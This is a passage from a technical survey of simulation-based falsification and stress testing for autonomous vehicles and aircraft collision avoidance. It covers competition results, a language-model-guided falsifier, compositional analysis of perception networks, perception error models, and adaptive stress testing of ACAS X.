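Each tool has ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The teams choose the shape of the input signals in one format, and the organisers fix it in the other, for example by holding the throttle and brake constant for five seconds at a time. Because the teams run the tools on their own machines, Khandait and colleagues compare the number of simulations rather than running time. They also re-check the submitted counterexamples where their software supports the model. The software rejected some of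 ARIsTEO's inputs for the fuel controller because the throttle had to stay below 61.2 and the exported file had rounded a slightly lower value up to 61.2.

The table gives the average number of simulations in successful trials for some of the 2026 results with fixed input shapes. All ten trials succeeded unless the table gives a lower number of successes.

| Requirement | Random | ATheNA (annealing) | ARIsTEO (surrogate) | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian) | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | GLLMPro (language model) |
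|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | none | none | none | 1,132 (5 of 10) | 31 | 1 |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 19 | 83 | 22 | 14 | 21 | 1 |
| First gear held for 2.5 s after each shift into it | 21 | 86 | 14 | 10 | 41 | 36 |
| Fourth gear held for 2.5 s after each shift into it | 48 | 119 | 31 | 37 | 23 | 161 |
| Speed below 35 for 4 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 157 | 131 | 270 | 305 | 34 | 31 |
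| One rule on the gaps between the five cars | 37 | 92 | 33 | 32 | 5 | 251 (7 of 10) |

No tool was best throughout, and Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner. The tools also ran under different conditions. ATheNA's team studied each model before writing the tool's second score, Ψ-TaLiRo had to split 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, and CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations per trial. No tool in the 2026 competition broke the steam condenser's requirement. FReaK, which didn't take part, had broken it in all ten trials the year before, after an average of 45 simulations.

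The shape of the input can matter more than the choice of search algorithm. Where the organisers fixed the shape, random sampling found a violation of the first-gear rule in every trial, after about 21 simulations. Where they did not, it found one in only one trial out of ten, after 923 simulations. Sudden changes of throttle and brake probably cause more gear changes, which create more chances to break the rule.

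### A language model as the search algorithm

In LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented in September 2026, a language model chooses every input. The prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and a record of the last ten runs. The record gives each run's input, score, samples of the output signals, and *critical time*, the moment that determined the score. For the near miss, the critical time is the twentieth second.

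If a formula has nested time windows, the program finds the critical time by working from the outermost window inward. Suppose the formula requires that, for every moment, a signal x is at least 0 at some point between one and three seconds later. The program first finds the moment when this condition has its lowest score, then finds when x was highest between one and three seconds after that moment. Lowering x at that time would usually lower the score.

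On its first attempt, the open model gpt-oss-20b found a scenario that broke the speed limit. Its reasoning began, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." It then proposed full throttle and no braking.

For the main comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and the format with free input shapes. They ranked tools by the number of successful trials, then by the average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier placed first in 14 of 21 cases, including two ties with FReaK. It broke six specifications on the first run. Three of these were easy, because random sampling needed only 8 to 15 runs to break them, but on the other three random sampling found no violation in 1,500 runs.

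LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of four of the specifications, but it was limited to 100 simulations per trial. Two of the four were gear rules, whose flat scores give the model little information to guide the search.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, different versions of the prompt to find out which information helped. With only numbered inputs and scores, the model needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one trial. Giving it the names and the formula reduced the average to 1.4 simulations, and it never failed. On the rule that limits speed to 50 in the first 8 seconds, the names and the formula raised the number of successful trials from five to nine, but the model still needed 51 simulations on average. Adding the output signals reduced this to 14, and adding the critical time reduced it to 9.

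More information didn't always help. On one car-following rule, the model succeeded in all ten trials when given only numbers, after 12 simulations on average, but in only seven when given the full prompt, after an average of 29.

The method also uses fewer simulations, but its decisions are slower and more expensive. On the transmission model, each step with gpt-5-mini took 82 seconds. If a simulation takes less than a second, a conventional search can run dozens of scenarios in that time. The approach makes more sense when one simulation takes an hour.

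Familiarity with the benchmarks could explain part of the result. The ARCH-COMP competition has published reports since 2017, and the transmission model is older still, although *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), the source of the competing tools' scores, appeared in December 2025, after the release of gpt-5-mini. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Their tests of the prompt can't rule it out either, because a name like "throttle" helps a model both reason about a car and recognise the benchmark.

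Some of the results suggest that memory isn't the main explanation. The gear rules are equally public, yet the model never broke two of them. On one magnet requirement, gpt-5-nano succeeded at the first attempt even without names or a formula, which left it little to recognise. It may have proposed regular values, such as the middle or the end of every range, which random sampling almost never produces. To measure the effect of familiarity, researchers could rename the signals, change the limits, or test an unpublished model.

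### One fault, many counterexamples

A competition trial can end at the first counterexample, but developers want to know about every fault. If the search continues, it often returns the same fault. In the transmission example, changing the last throttle setting gives a new counterexample with the same score and cause. A search that favours low scores will keep producing such variants.

In 20,635 tests, SafePlanner recorded 520 hazardous behaviours. Kim and colleagues sorted them into 156 cases using Apollo's internal messages and simulator data, then traced these to 15 faults. One fault, which prevented the car from completing turns at intersections, caused 88 of the 520 behaviours. Another, which made the car hit a stopped vehicle, caused only two, so the number of hazardous behaviours a fault causes is a poor guide to how serious it is.

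Genetic algorithms tend to produce similar scenarios because the descendants of one successful scenario can take over the population. Chi and colleagues measured this repetition by comparing the paths of the other vehicles in different scenarios, after stretching or compressing time to align them. LawBreaker generated identical paths for some vehicles. The median difference between paths was 40 for LawBreaker, 62 for ABLE and 74 for ROMAN.

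A simple remedy is to add a reward for novelty and minimise

ρ(x) − λ · d(x)

where d(x) is the distance from scenario x to the nearest failure already found, and λ sets the weight of novelty. With λ = 1, a violation with ρ = −1 at a distance of 0.1 scores −1.1. A passing scenario with ρ = 0.2 at a distance of 2 scores −1.8, so the search explores around the passing scenario instead. If λ is too large, the search moves away from every failure before it has examined the area, and if it is too small, the repetition continues.

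Another remedy is to remove a requirement from the list once a scenario has broken it. ROMAN does this when it tests Apollo, and MORLOT directs its search at the requirements that are still unbroken. A search can also keep several goals separate. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of input disturbances that reduce performance a lot while changing the input little. It keeps combinations that no other beats on both counts and favors those with few others nearby. In one experiment with many such trade-offs, it scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly it found them all, compared with 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a search that combined both goals in one number.

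All of these methods depend on how they define the difference between scenarios. Scenarios with very different traffic can fail because of the same line of code, and nearly identical ones can fail for different reasons. Distances between scenarios therefore measure how varied the tests are, but only an analysis like the one for SafePlanner can show how many faults the tests found.

### When random sampling is enough

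Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive samplers for collecting varied counterexamples, because active samplers tend to produce counterexamples that are similar to each other. Random sampling also needs no tuning, and testers can run all the scenarios at the same time on different machines. A guided search can't do this because it needs the scores from earlier scenarios to choose the next one.

How quickly random sampling finds a failure depends on how common failures are. In one VerifAI experiment, a neural network had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and it failed for 38 of 1,000 random combinations of starting position, angle, pole length and pole mass. At that rate, random sampling finds a failure after about 26 runs on average, so a guided search could save at most 25 short simulations. If only one scenario in 10,000 fails, 1,500 random runs have a 14% chance of finding a failure,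 and a guided search can help much more.

Guided search also needs a score that changes as it gets closer to a violation. On the gear rules in the table, where the score often stays flat, random sampling needed fewer simulations than the tool based on GPT-5. *AIM* uses random search as a baseline to check how difficult a problem is and whether it needs a search algorithm. The MORLOT replication adds the condition that both methods must detect failures in the same way.

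## Dividing the search between the system and its learned component

Most of the searches described so far run the complete system for every scenario they try. If the system has a camera, the simulator must render every frame and the neural network must process it. *Compositional falsification*, which Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia introduced in 2017, avoids much of this work. It first identifies, without using images, the situations in which an error by the network could turn a safe run into a violation. It then looks for real errors only in those situations, and runs the complete system on the ones it finds.

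For example, four numbers might describe a scenario for the emergency brake: the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle, the obstacle's sideways position and the brightness of the image. With ten values for each, an exhaustive search needs 10,000 full simulations. The divided search runs 100 simulations to cover speed and distance, then repeats them once with different assumptions about the network. The network then labels up to 1,000 single images, and only a few full simulations remain.

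### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm takes a model of the system and an STL specification. For the brake, a "start" means an initial speed and an initial distance.

1. Replace the network with a stand-in that always gives the correct label. This is easy in a simulator, which stores the obstacle's true position.
2. Simulate this optimistic system from many starts, and record the set U⁺ from which it meets the specification.
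3. Replace the network with a stand-in that always gives the wrong label, and record the set U⁻ from which this pessimistic system meets the specification.
4. Remove U⁻ from U⁺. What remains is the *region of uncertainty*, the starts that are safe if the network is right and unsafe if it is wrong.
5. Search the images that belong to this region for ones that the real network mislabels.
6. Run the original system with those starts and images, and keep the runs that violate the specification.

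The algorithm returns these counterexamples together with the starts from which even the optimistic system failed.

Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² and has a radar that applies the brakes 30 m from any obstacle, whatever the camera detects. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop, so the radar is enough even if the network makes errors. At 25 m/s it needs 39 m. If the car starts less than 39 m from the obstacle, it crashes even with perfect perception. If it starts farther away, it stops only if the camera detects the obstacle in time. The region of uncertainty at this speed therefore begins at 39 m.

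Dreossi and colleagues described an iterative version in 2018. If a mislabelled image does not lead to a violation, the program updates the region and searches the images again, until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Testers can also skip the pessimistic analysis and treat all of U⁺ as uncertain, which requires fewer simulations but leaves more images to search.

### From starts to images

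The first half of the algorithm produces speeds and distances, but the network receives images, so someone has to specify which images correspond to each start. In the braking study, Dreossi and colleagues did this by hand. Each of the three image parameters (sideways position, distance and brightness) ran from 0 to 1. The pairs of values they report fit a distance parameter equal to the real distance divided by 200 m, so a start at 40 m corresponds to images with a distance parameter of 0.2. The braking model doesn't include sideways position or brightness, so the search can choose any values for them.

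A simulator that renders its own images provides this link automatically. With recorded photographs, somebody has to measure how far away each obstacle was.

To find mislabelled images, the program samples points from the cube formed by the three numbers, generates an image for each point, and runs the network on it. It then interpolates between the results to make an approximate map of where the network fails. It adds samples until the map differs from the network's results on at most a chosen share of new test images.

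The samples should be evenly spread, because random sampling leaves gaps that may contain a small cluster of errors. A grid avoids this problem, but 1,000 grid points in three dimensions include only ten values of each parameter, and testers must choose the grid spacing in advance.

Mathematicians measure evenness by *discrepancy*, the largest difference between the share of samples in any box inside the cube and that box's share of the volume. If a box takes up 10% of the cube but contains only 70 of 1,000 samples, the discrepancy is at least 0.03. The Halton sequences described earlier have low discrepancy, and lattice sequences do too. In a lattice sequence of m samples, sample number i has the coordinates i/m and the fractional parts of i·α and i·β, where α and β are irrational. With α = √2 and β = √3, the third of 1,000 samples is (0.003, 0.243, 0.196). Because α and β are irrational,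 no value of any parameter repeats.

Dreossi and colleagues used 1,000 lattice points to examine two image classifiers, AlexNet (2012) and Inception-v3 (2015). Both are now of historical interest only, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current detectors. AlexNet mostly missed cars in the middle of the road, between the two lanes. Inception-v3 made fewer errors, but one, for a car 4.88 m away, was isolated among many correct labels. On 300 random test images, the maps differed from AlexNet in 8.7% of cases and from Inception-v3 in 17.3%. The maps therefore only show where errors are likely, and the final simulation has to use the real network.

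### The braking study

The test system was a computer model of a car with an automatic transmission and an emergency brake, approaching a stationary vehicle. The initial speed ranged from 0 to 40 mph and the initial distance from 0 to 60 m, and the specification required the distance to stay above zero at all times. Radars measured the distance up to 30 m. Beyond that, the brake depended on the camera and the network, which could put the brake into a warning mode. The network could therefore affect the outcome only if the car started more than 30 m away.

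The table shows the results for AlexNet.

| Initial speed | Initial distance | Network's label | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | wrong | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | wrong | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | correct | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | wrong | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | correct | 12.41 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | wrong | 9.93 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | wrong | 7.67 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | wrong | 7.40 |

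The two starting conditions that appear twice are the most informative. Starting from 27 mph and 45 m, the network missed a vehicle in the middle of the road, and the car hit it. When Dreossi and colleagues moved the vehicle to the right, the network recognised it and the car stopped in time. The sideways position affects the braking model only through the network's label, so the label must have caused the collision. The last three rows show errors that did no harm.

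Inception-v3's error at 4.88 m made no difference either, because the brake uses only the radars at that distance. Starting from there, the car crashed at any initial speed from 4 to 40 mph, even with the correct label.

The robustness value here is the smallest distance in metres, so −24.60 apparently means that the simulated car went through the obstacle and stopped 24.6 m beyond it. Yet a car at 25 mph needs only about 8 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², and the radars cover the last 30 m. The paper doesn't explain why the car failed to stop, or why it stopped from 24 mph and 35 m but not from 25 mph and 40 m. The study shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence about real emergency brakes.

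Dreossi and colleagues' 2019 journal version added the cow detector mentioned earlier. It was a small eight-layer network, built for the study and trained on 800 images, and it too is now only of historical interest. They moved the cow up to 4 m to either side, rotated it and changed the amount of red in the image. They sampled these three parameters with a Halton sequence and with a grid, and found a cluster of errors both times. Most of the mislabelled images they then tried in the driving simulator led to a collision, although they don't report how many they tried.

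This second study did not use the perfect and always-wrong stand-ins. They would have narrowed the search little, because the brake relied on the camera alone. With a network that always missed the cow, the car would never brake, so almost every starting condition from which it could stop in time would be in the region of uncertainty.

### Errors that come and go

The algorithm ignores every starting condition from which the car stays safe even if the network is always wrong. This is justified only if an always-wrong network is the worst case, but sometimes a network that is wrong only part of the time is more dangerous.

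Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². Its camera takes 20 images per second, and the controller brakes fully whenever the network detects an obstacle in the current image. A radar detects the van from 60 m away. Because radars often react to harmless objects such as bridges, the controller ignores the radar until the two sensors have disagreed continuously for half a second. It then treats the camera as faulty and brakes on the radar signal alone.

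With a perfect network, the car brakes immediately and stops after 25 m. With an always-wrong network, it travels 10 m before the radar takes over and another 25 m while braking, so it stops 25 m short of the van. This start is safe in both cases, so it is outside the region of uncertainty and the algorithm never examines it.

Now suppose the network detects the van in every tenth image. It never misses the van for more than 0.45 seconds (nine images) in a row, so the radar never takes over. The car brakes for only 0.05 seconds of every half second, which gives an average deceleration of 0.8 m/s². It hits the van at √(400 − 2 × 0.8 × 60) ≈ 17 m/s, or about 63 km/h. If the network missed the van in every image, the radar would take over and the car would not crash.

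Other intuitions about what is safer can fail too. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a car is safer if it starts closer to an obstacle. The car travels at 11 m/s, and once a second it has a chance of detecting the obstacle and braking at 10 m/s². That chance is 35% at 13 m and 30% at 14 m. Working through the paper's equations, we find that the car stops in time in about 32% of runs from 13 m and 30% from 14 m. In the paper's larger experiments, greater distance and lower speed were safer in most situations but not all.

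Errors can also improve safety. A network that detects an obstacle where there is none may slow the car down before it reaches a real one. A start from which the optimistic system fails could therefore be safe with the real network. Testers should rerun such starts on the complete system before reporting them as counterexamples.

The problem arises because the two stand-ins behave the same way in every frame. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that a real detector's errors tend to come in runs, because the weather and the car's position hardly change from one image to the next. Their brake responds only if the network detected the obstacle in at least two of the last three images. A single miss after several detections therefore has no effect, but two misses in a row keep the brake from responding.

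A falsification tool could avoid the problem by choosing the network's output separately for each image. A ten-second run with 20 images per second has 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences of labels, which is too many to try, but the tool could search them the same way it would search sequences of throttle settings.

The always-wrong stand-in also works only for a network with two possible outputs. If a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, its estimate can be wrong by 1 m or by 100 m, so testers have to decide how large an error to allow. Almost every start becomes uncertain if they allow any error, but they may miss the errors that cause crashes if they allow only small ones. To choose a realistic limit, they need data on the network's actual errors.

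### Replacing the network with its error rates

A *perception error model* describes how often and in what way perception is wrong, without reproducing the network. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes it as

PEM(W) = W + ε

where W is the true state of the surroundings and ε is the error. The paper considers random jumps, measurement noise and a constant bias of limited size. A companion paper, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), concentrates on missed detections and noise. With such a model, a simulator can calculate what the controller receives directly from the true positions, so it doesn't need to render images or run the network.

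*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a controller steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

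The researchers divided position into five classes and heading into three, then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one class with another. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

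These percentages and a similar table for position replaced the camera and the network. Together with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, they formed a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probability of each next state.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The network estimates the position correctly with probability 0.842 and estimates the heading as left with probability 0.304. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the two estimates as independent, so the probability of both is about 0.26. The controller then turns right, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. In this state, the network estimates a central position with probability 0.339 and a left heading with probability 0.107, so the probability of both is about 0.036. The controller turns right again, and the aircraft exceeds 35 degrees.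 This one sequence has a probability of 0.26 × 0.036, or nearly 1%. A program called PRISM adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end in a violation.

The study also tested a run-time guard, which rejects an image if certain values inside the network suggest a large error. About 82% of the images passed, and heading accuracy was 76% on these, compared with 70% on all images. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. In the model, the probability of ten straight rejections is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This calculation assumes that the rejections are independent, but if fog causes the first one, it is likely to cause the next nine too.

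Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a representative set of images and conditions that don't change over time. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that changes in lighting have a large effect. When they split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones, the accuracy for heading was 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably starts on the centre line and heading straight, the worst-case probability of a violation within 40 steps was 3% in bright conditions and 55% in the dark. A model based on all the images gave 31%.

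The combined model is misleading even if the share of dark images is realistic. It samples bright or dark images independently at each step, so it leaves out the long runs of errors that happen at night.

Error rates are also uncertain because they are estimated from a limited number of images. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a range for each rate. It divides the distance to the obstacle into bands and calculates a confidence interval for the detection rate in each band. It then extends both ends of the interval by the amount a fitted curve of the detection rate changes across the band. For example, if the network detects the obstacle in 80 of 100 images, the 95% interval is about 0.71 to 0.87. If the curve changes by 0.10 within the band, the interval becomes 0.61 to 0.97.

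They tested this on an emergency brake in CARLA that used the detector YOLO11. The brake failed in 330 of 500 runs, each starting at 20 m/s, 50 m from a parked car. The predicted range contained the measured failure rate at every band width they tried, while the range from an earlier method without confidence intervals never did. However, the ranges can be very wide, and the guarantee depends on the fitted curve changing at least as much within each band as the true detection rate does.

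In falsification, using an error model in place of the real network means each run takes much less computation, and the search can target unlikely sequences of errors. However, the real network might not make those errors in that order on any images. As in compositional falsification, testers have to confirm each failure with the real network in the complete system.

### Contracts for perception

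Engineers can calculate how good the network has to be, instead of measuring how good it is. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for the taxiing aircraft. They first checked that the controller was safe with perfect perception. They then removed the network and let the estimates take any value at every step. A program worked backwards from each violation to find the sequences of estimates that made it unavoidable. The set of all remaining sequences is called the *weakest assumption*. The system is safe with any network that satisfies this assumption, but a network that breaks it can cause a violation.

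Such a contract would have caught the network that detects the van in every tenth image, because the program covers every possible sequence of estimates instead of only two constant ones.

The program also derives rules for single images. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the centre line and points more than about 12 degrees to the right. The rules allow the network to place the aircraft near the centre if it still estimates a heading to the right, or to estimate a straight heading if it still places the aircraft on the right. In both cases the controller correctly turns left, although an ordinary accuracy score would count both estimates as errors. Boeing used these rules to help work out its requirements for the network.

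The contracts can be fairly small. With three position classes, the contract had 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft had 99. With 101 position classes, the contract had 301 states and the model had 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds. But the method needs a model with a limited number of states, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide.

Nobody can prove that a large network satisfies such a contract on every possible image. Engineers can test the network on labelled images, or run a monitor that checks its outputs while the aircraft is moving and intervenes if they break the contract. The monitor usually has access only to the network's estimates, not to the aircraft's true position, so it has to forbid some sequences of estimates that would have been harmless. For both versions of TaxiNet that Păsăreanu and colleagues examined, the probability that the monitor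 would have to intervene approached 100% as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

Watson and colleagues add that engineers can't tell from a broken contract how unsafe the system is. A network that breaks the contract once in a million images fails the test just like one that breaks it in every second image. Error models distinguish these cases, so the two approaches complement each other. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers another option, a graded score for each error based on the effort a car would need to avoid a collision. For objects that aren't there, it measures the unnecessary braking over time, and for missed objects it measures the hardest braking needed to avoid them.

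Engineers can also use what they know about the network's errors to correct it while the car is driving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a program that adjusts the network's output before it reaches the controller. Most of the time, the car steered much as it would have with perfect perception, but it steered more sharply at a point where the track began to curve more and the program's estimate of the error became very uncertain.

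### When one network does everything

All of these methods need the network to pass the rest of the system a description of the world, such as a label or a position, that testers can compare with the truth and replace. An end-to-end driving model outputs a planned path directly, without producing such a description.

Some end-to-end models also output a map of the road and the vehicles around the car, but the path they plan may not depend on it. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues described earlier, moving the car to other positions lowered the planning score sharply but barely changed the map score. Map errors can hardly explain such a large drop, so testers can't treat a perfect map as a substitute for perfect perception.

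Testers could instead divide the system after the path, between the model that outputs it and the controller that follows it. An expert driving program could then serve as the perfect stand-in. The always-wrong stand-in is harder to define, because a path can be wrong in countless ways. If it may output any path, it can take a moving car off the road from almost any start, so the region of uncertainty contains nearly every scenario the expert can handle. Testers can still remove scenarios in which even the expert crashes, as *From Attacks to Curricula* does, but they have to run the complete model on all the others.

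Testers can again divide the system from its learned component if the car has a separate, conventional program that checks each proposed path and brakes if the path is unsafe. They can then simulate the car with a model that proposes the most dangerous path the checker would accept. If the simulated car stays safe from a given start, the real model's errors can't make the car unsafe from that start, provided that the checker receives correct information about the car's surroundings. If that information comes from another neural network, testers can apply the original method to that network.

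## Finding the most likely failure

A search for the lowest robustness value favours the worst violation, which is often not the failure engineers should fix first. The worst crash may require an oncoming car to swerve across the centre line at the last moment, which drivers very rarely do. A fault that makes a car hit pedestrians at 20 km/h whenever its sensor misses them twice in a row may injure far more people.

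Protecting against a rare failure can make a system worse in ordinary use. For example, the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Earlier instructions would make it better at handling sudden manoeuvres, but pilots would receive more unnecessary alerts. The designers have to know how likely such manoeuvres are to decide whether earlier instructions are worthwhile.

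Corso and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure as a separate task from finding any failure or estimating the total probability of failure. One method is *adaptive stress testing*, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). It searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. The search does not account for severity, so engineers who care only about serious collisions must define failure to include only those.

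### A reward for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing divides a simulation run into short time steps. At each step there is a *disturbance*, an event in the environment such as a small sensor error, a pilot turning, or a pedestrian speeding up. A probability model p(x | s) gives the likelihood of each disturbance x when the simulation is in state s. An ordinary simulation draws the disturbances at random, but in adaptive stress testing an adversary chooses them, while the system under test reacts as usual.

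The adversary learns from a reward. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define it as

R(s, x) =
- R_E, if the run has ended in a failure
- −d, if the run has ended without a failure
- log p(x | s), at every earlier step

R_E is a nonnegative constant, and d is the *miss distance*, which measures how far the run was from a failure. For two aircraft, d is the distance between them at their closest point.

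The adversary tries to maximise the sum of its rewards. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the steps' log probabilities. Since the logarithm rises with the probability, the failing path with the largest sum is also the most probable one.

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian in a test run with three steps. At each step, nothing unusual happens with probability 0.79, the sensor misses the pedestrian with probability 0.20, and the pedestrian starts running with probability 0.01. Two sequences of these events lead to a collision.

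| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Impact speed | Probability | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing unusual | nothing unusual | pedestrian runs | 40 km/h | 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.01 = 0.006 | −5.08 |
| nothing unusual | sensor misses | sensor misses | 20 km/h | 0.79 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.032 | −3.45 |

A search for the most severe collision would return the first path. Adaptive stress testing returns the second, which is five times as likely and points to a problem with the sensor.

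This only works if R_E or the penalty for missing is large enough. In a run where nothing unusual happens and the car stops 2 m from the pedestrian, the logarithms add up to −0.71 and the penalty brings the total to −2.71. With R_E = 0, this harmless run scores better than either collision. With R_E = 100, the collisions score about 95 and 97, so the adversary first looks for a failure and then for a more likely one.

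The miss distance guides the search, much as the robustness value does in falsification. The original reward gave every run without a failure a score of minus infinity, so the algorithm sampled largely at random until it found a failure, as Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues explain.

### Searching with random seeds

Many simulators don't let other programs read or change their internal state. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X, for example, as a compiled program with hidden state. Lee and colleagues worked around this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A computer calculates these from a starting value, the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The adversary chooses a seed at each step, and the simulator turns it into a disturbance. To return to an earlier point in a run, the adversary restarts the simulation and replays the seeds up to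 that point. The simulator only has to output how likely each disturbance was, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.

The search algorithm, *Monte Carlo tree search*, stores the seeds it has tried as a tree, in which each branch is one choice of seed. In every simulation it follows the tree from the start of the run, adds a new point when it reaches the end of a branch, and completes the run with random seeds. It then uses the total reward to update the average for each seed along the way. At each point it follows the seed with the highest value of

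Q + c · √(ln N / n)

where Q is the seed's average reward so far, N is the number of visits to this point, and n is the number of times the search has tried this seed. The second term favours seeds with few trials. With c = 100, the value in the ACAS X study, suppose that after 100 visits one seed has an average of −500 from 50 trials and another has −520 from 5 trials. Their values are −470 and −424, so the search tries the second seed again.

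There are too many seeds to try them all, and if the algorithm picked a new one every time, it would never learn which are good. It therefore adds a new seed only when the number already tried at a point is below k·N^α, where N is the number of visits to that point. With the study's k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, this allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits.

Similar seeds don't produce similar disturbances, so the search can't improve a disturbance by changing its seed slightly. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used deep reinforcement learning instead. The adversary is a neural network that receives the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs the average of a bell curve for each disturbance. The program draws the disturbances from these curves. After each batch of simulations, it adjusts the network to make disturbances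 that led to high rewards more likely.

### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X. The failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, and their probabilities came from a model based on radar recordings of US air traffic. The simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The sensors had no noise.

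The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 simulations for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 25. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the tree search. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble and the adversary chose what the pilots did next, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

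In one of the 18, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb above the other aircraft. During the pilot's five-second delay, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began to climb from below. ACAS X then reversed its instruction, but the pilot's next delay left too little time. The probability density of this path was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Because the disturbances can take any value in a range, this number is useful only for comparing paths under the same model and is not a probability.

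With three aircraft, the search found a weakness in how the systems coordinate. They coordinate in pairs to set which aircraft climbs and which descends. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and the systems gave every pilot the same climb rate, so the aircraft came together without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this and were working on it.

The group adapted the method to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, by looking for encounters in which only one of them fails. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues run two simulators with the same seeds, one for each system. The adversary gains R_E if the first system fails and loses R_E if the second does. It also gains from a small miss distance in the first simulator and a large one in the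 second.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

| Only this system failed | Failing paths | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 39 | 22 |

The number of encounters is the better comparison, because several paths from one encounter may be variants of the same failure. The result agrees with ordinary simulations of 75 million encounters, in which a near mid-air collision was 17% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS. Some of the failures unique to ACAS X occur because it deliberately alerts later than TCAS. The delay is meant to avoid unnecessary warnings, but it leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, and Lee and colleagues report that their results contributed to the case for certifying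 it.

### A pedestrian crossing

Koren and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph (40 km/h). A simple program drove the car and ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. At each step, the adversary chose each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. If a run ended without a collision, the penalty was 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

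The researchers compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning in three scenarios. In the table, a score closer to zero means the path needed disturbances that were less unusual.

| Scenario | Tree search: steps to first collision | Tree search: score | Deep learning: steps | Deep learning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the lane | 4.9 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
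| One pedestrian, 4 m from the centre | 18,500 | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 16.1 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found better-scoring paths than tree search in all three cases. Part of the difference came from small sensor errors that tree search left in at every step, but its paths still scored worse when the researchers set those errors to zero.

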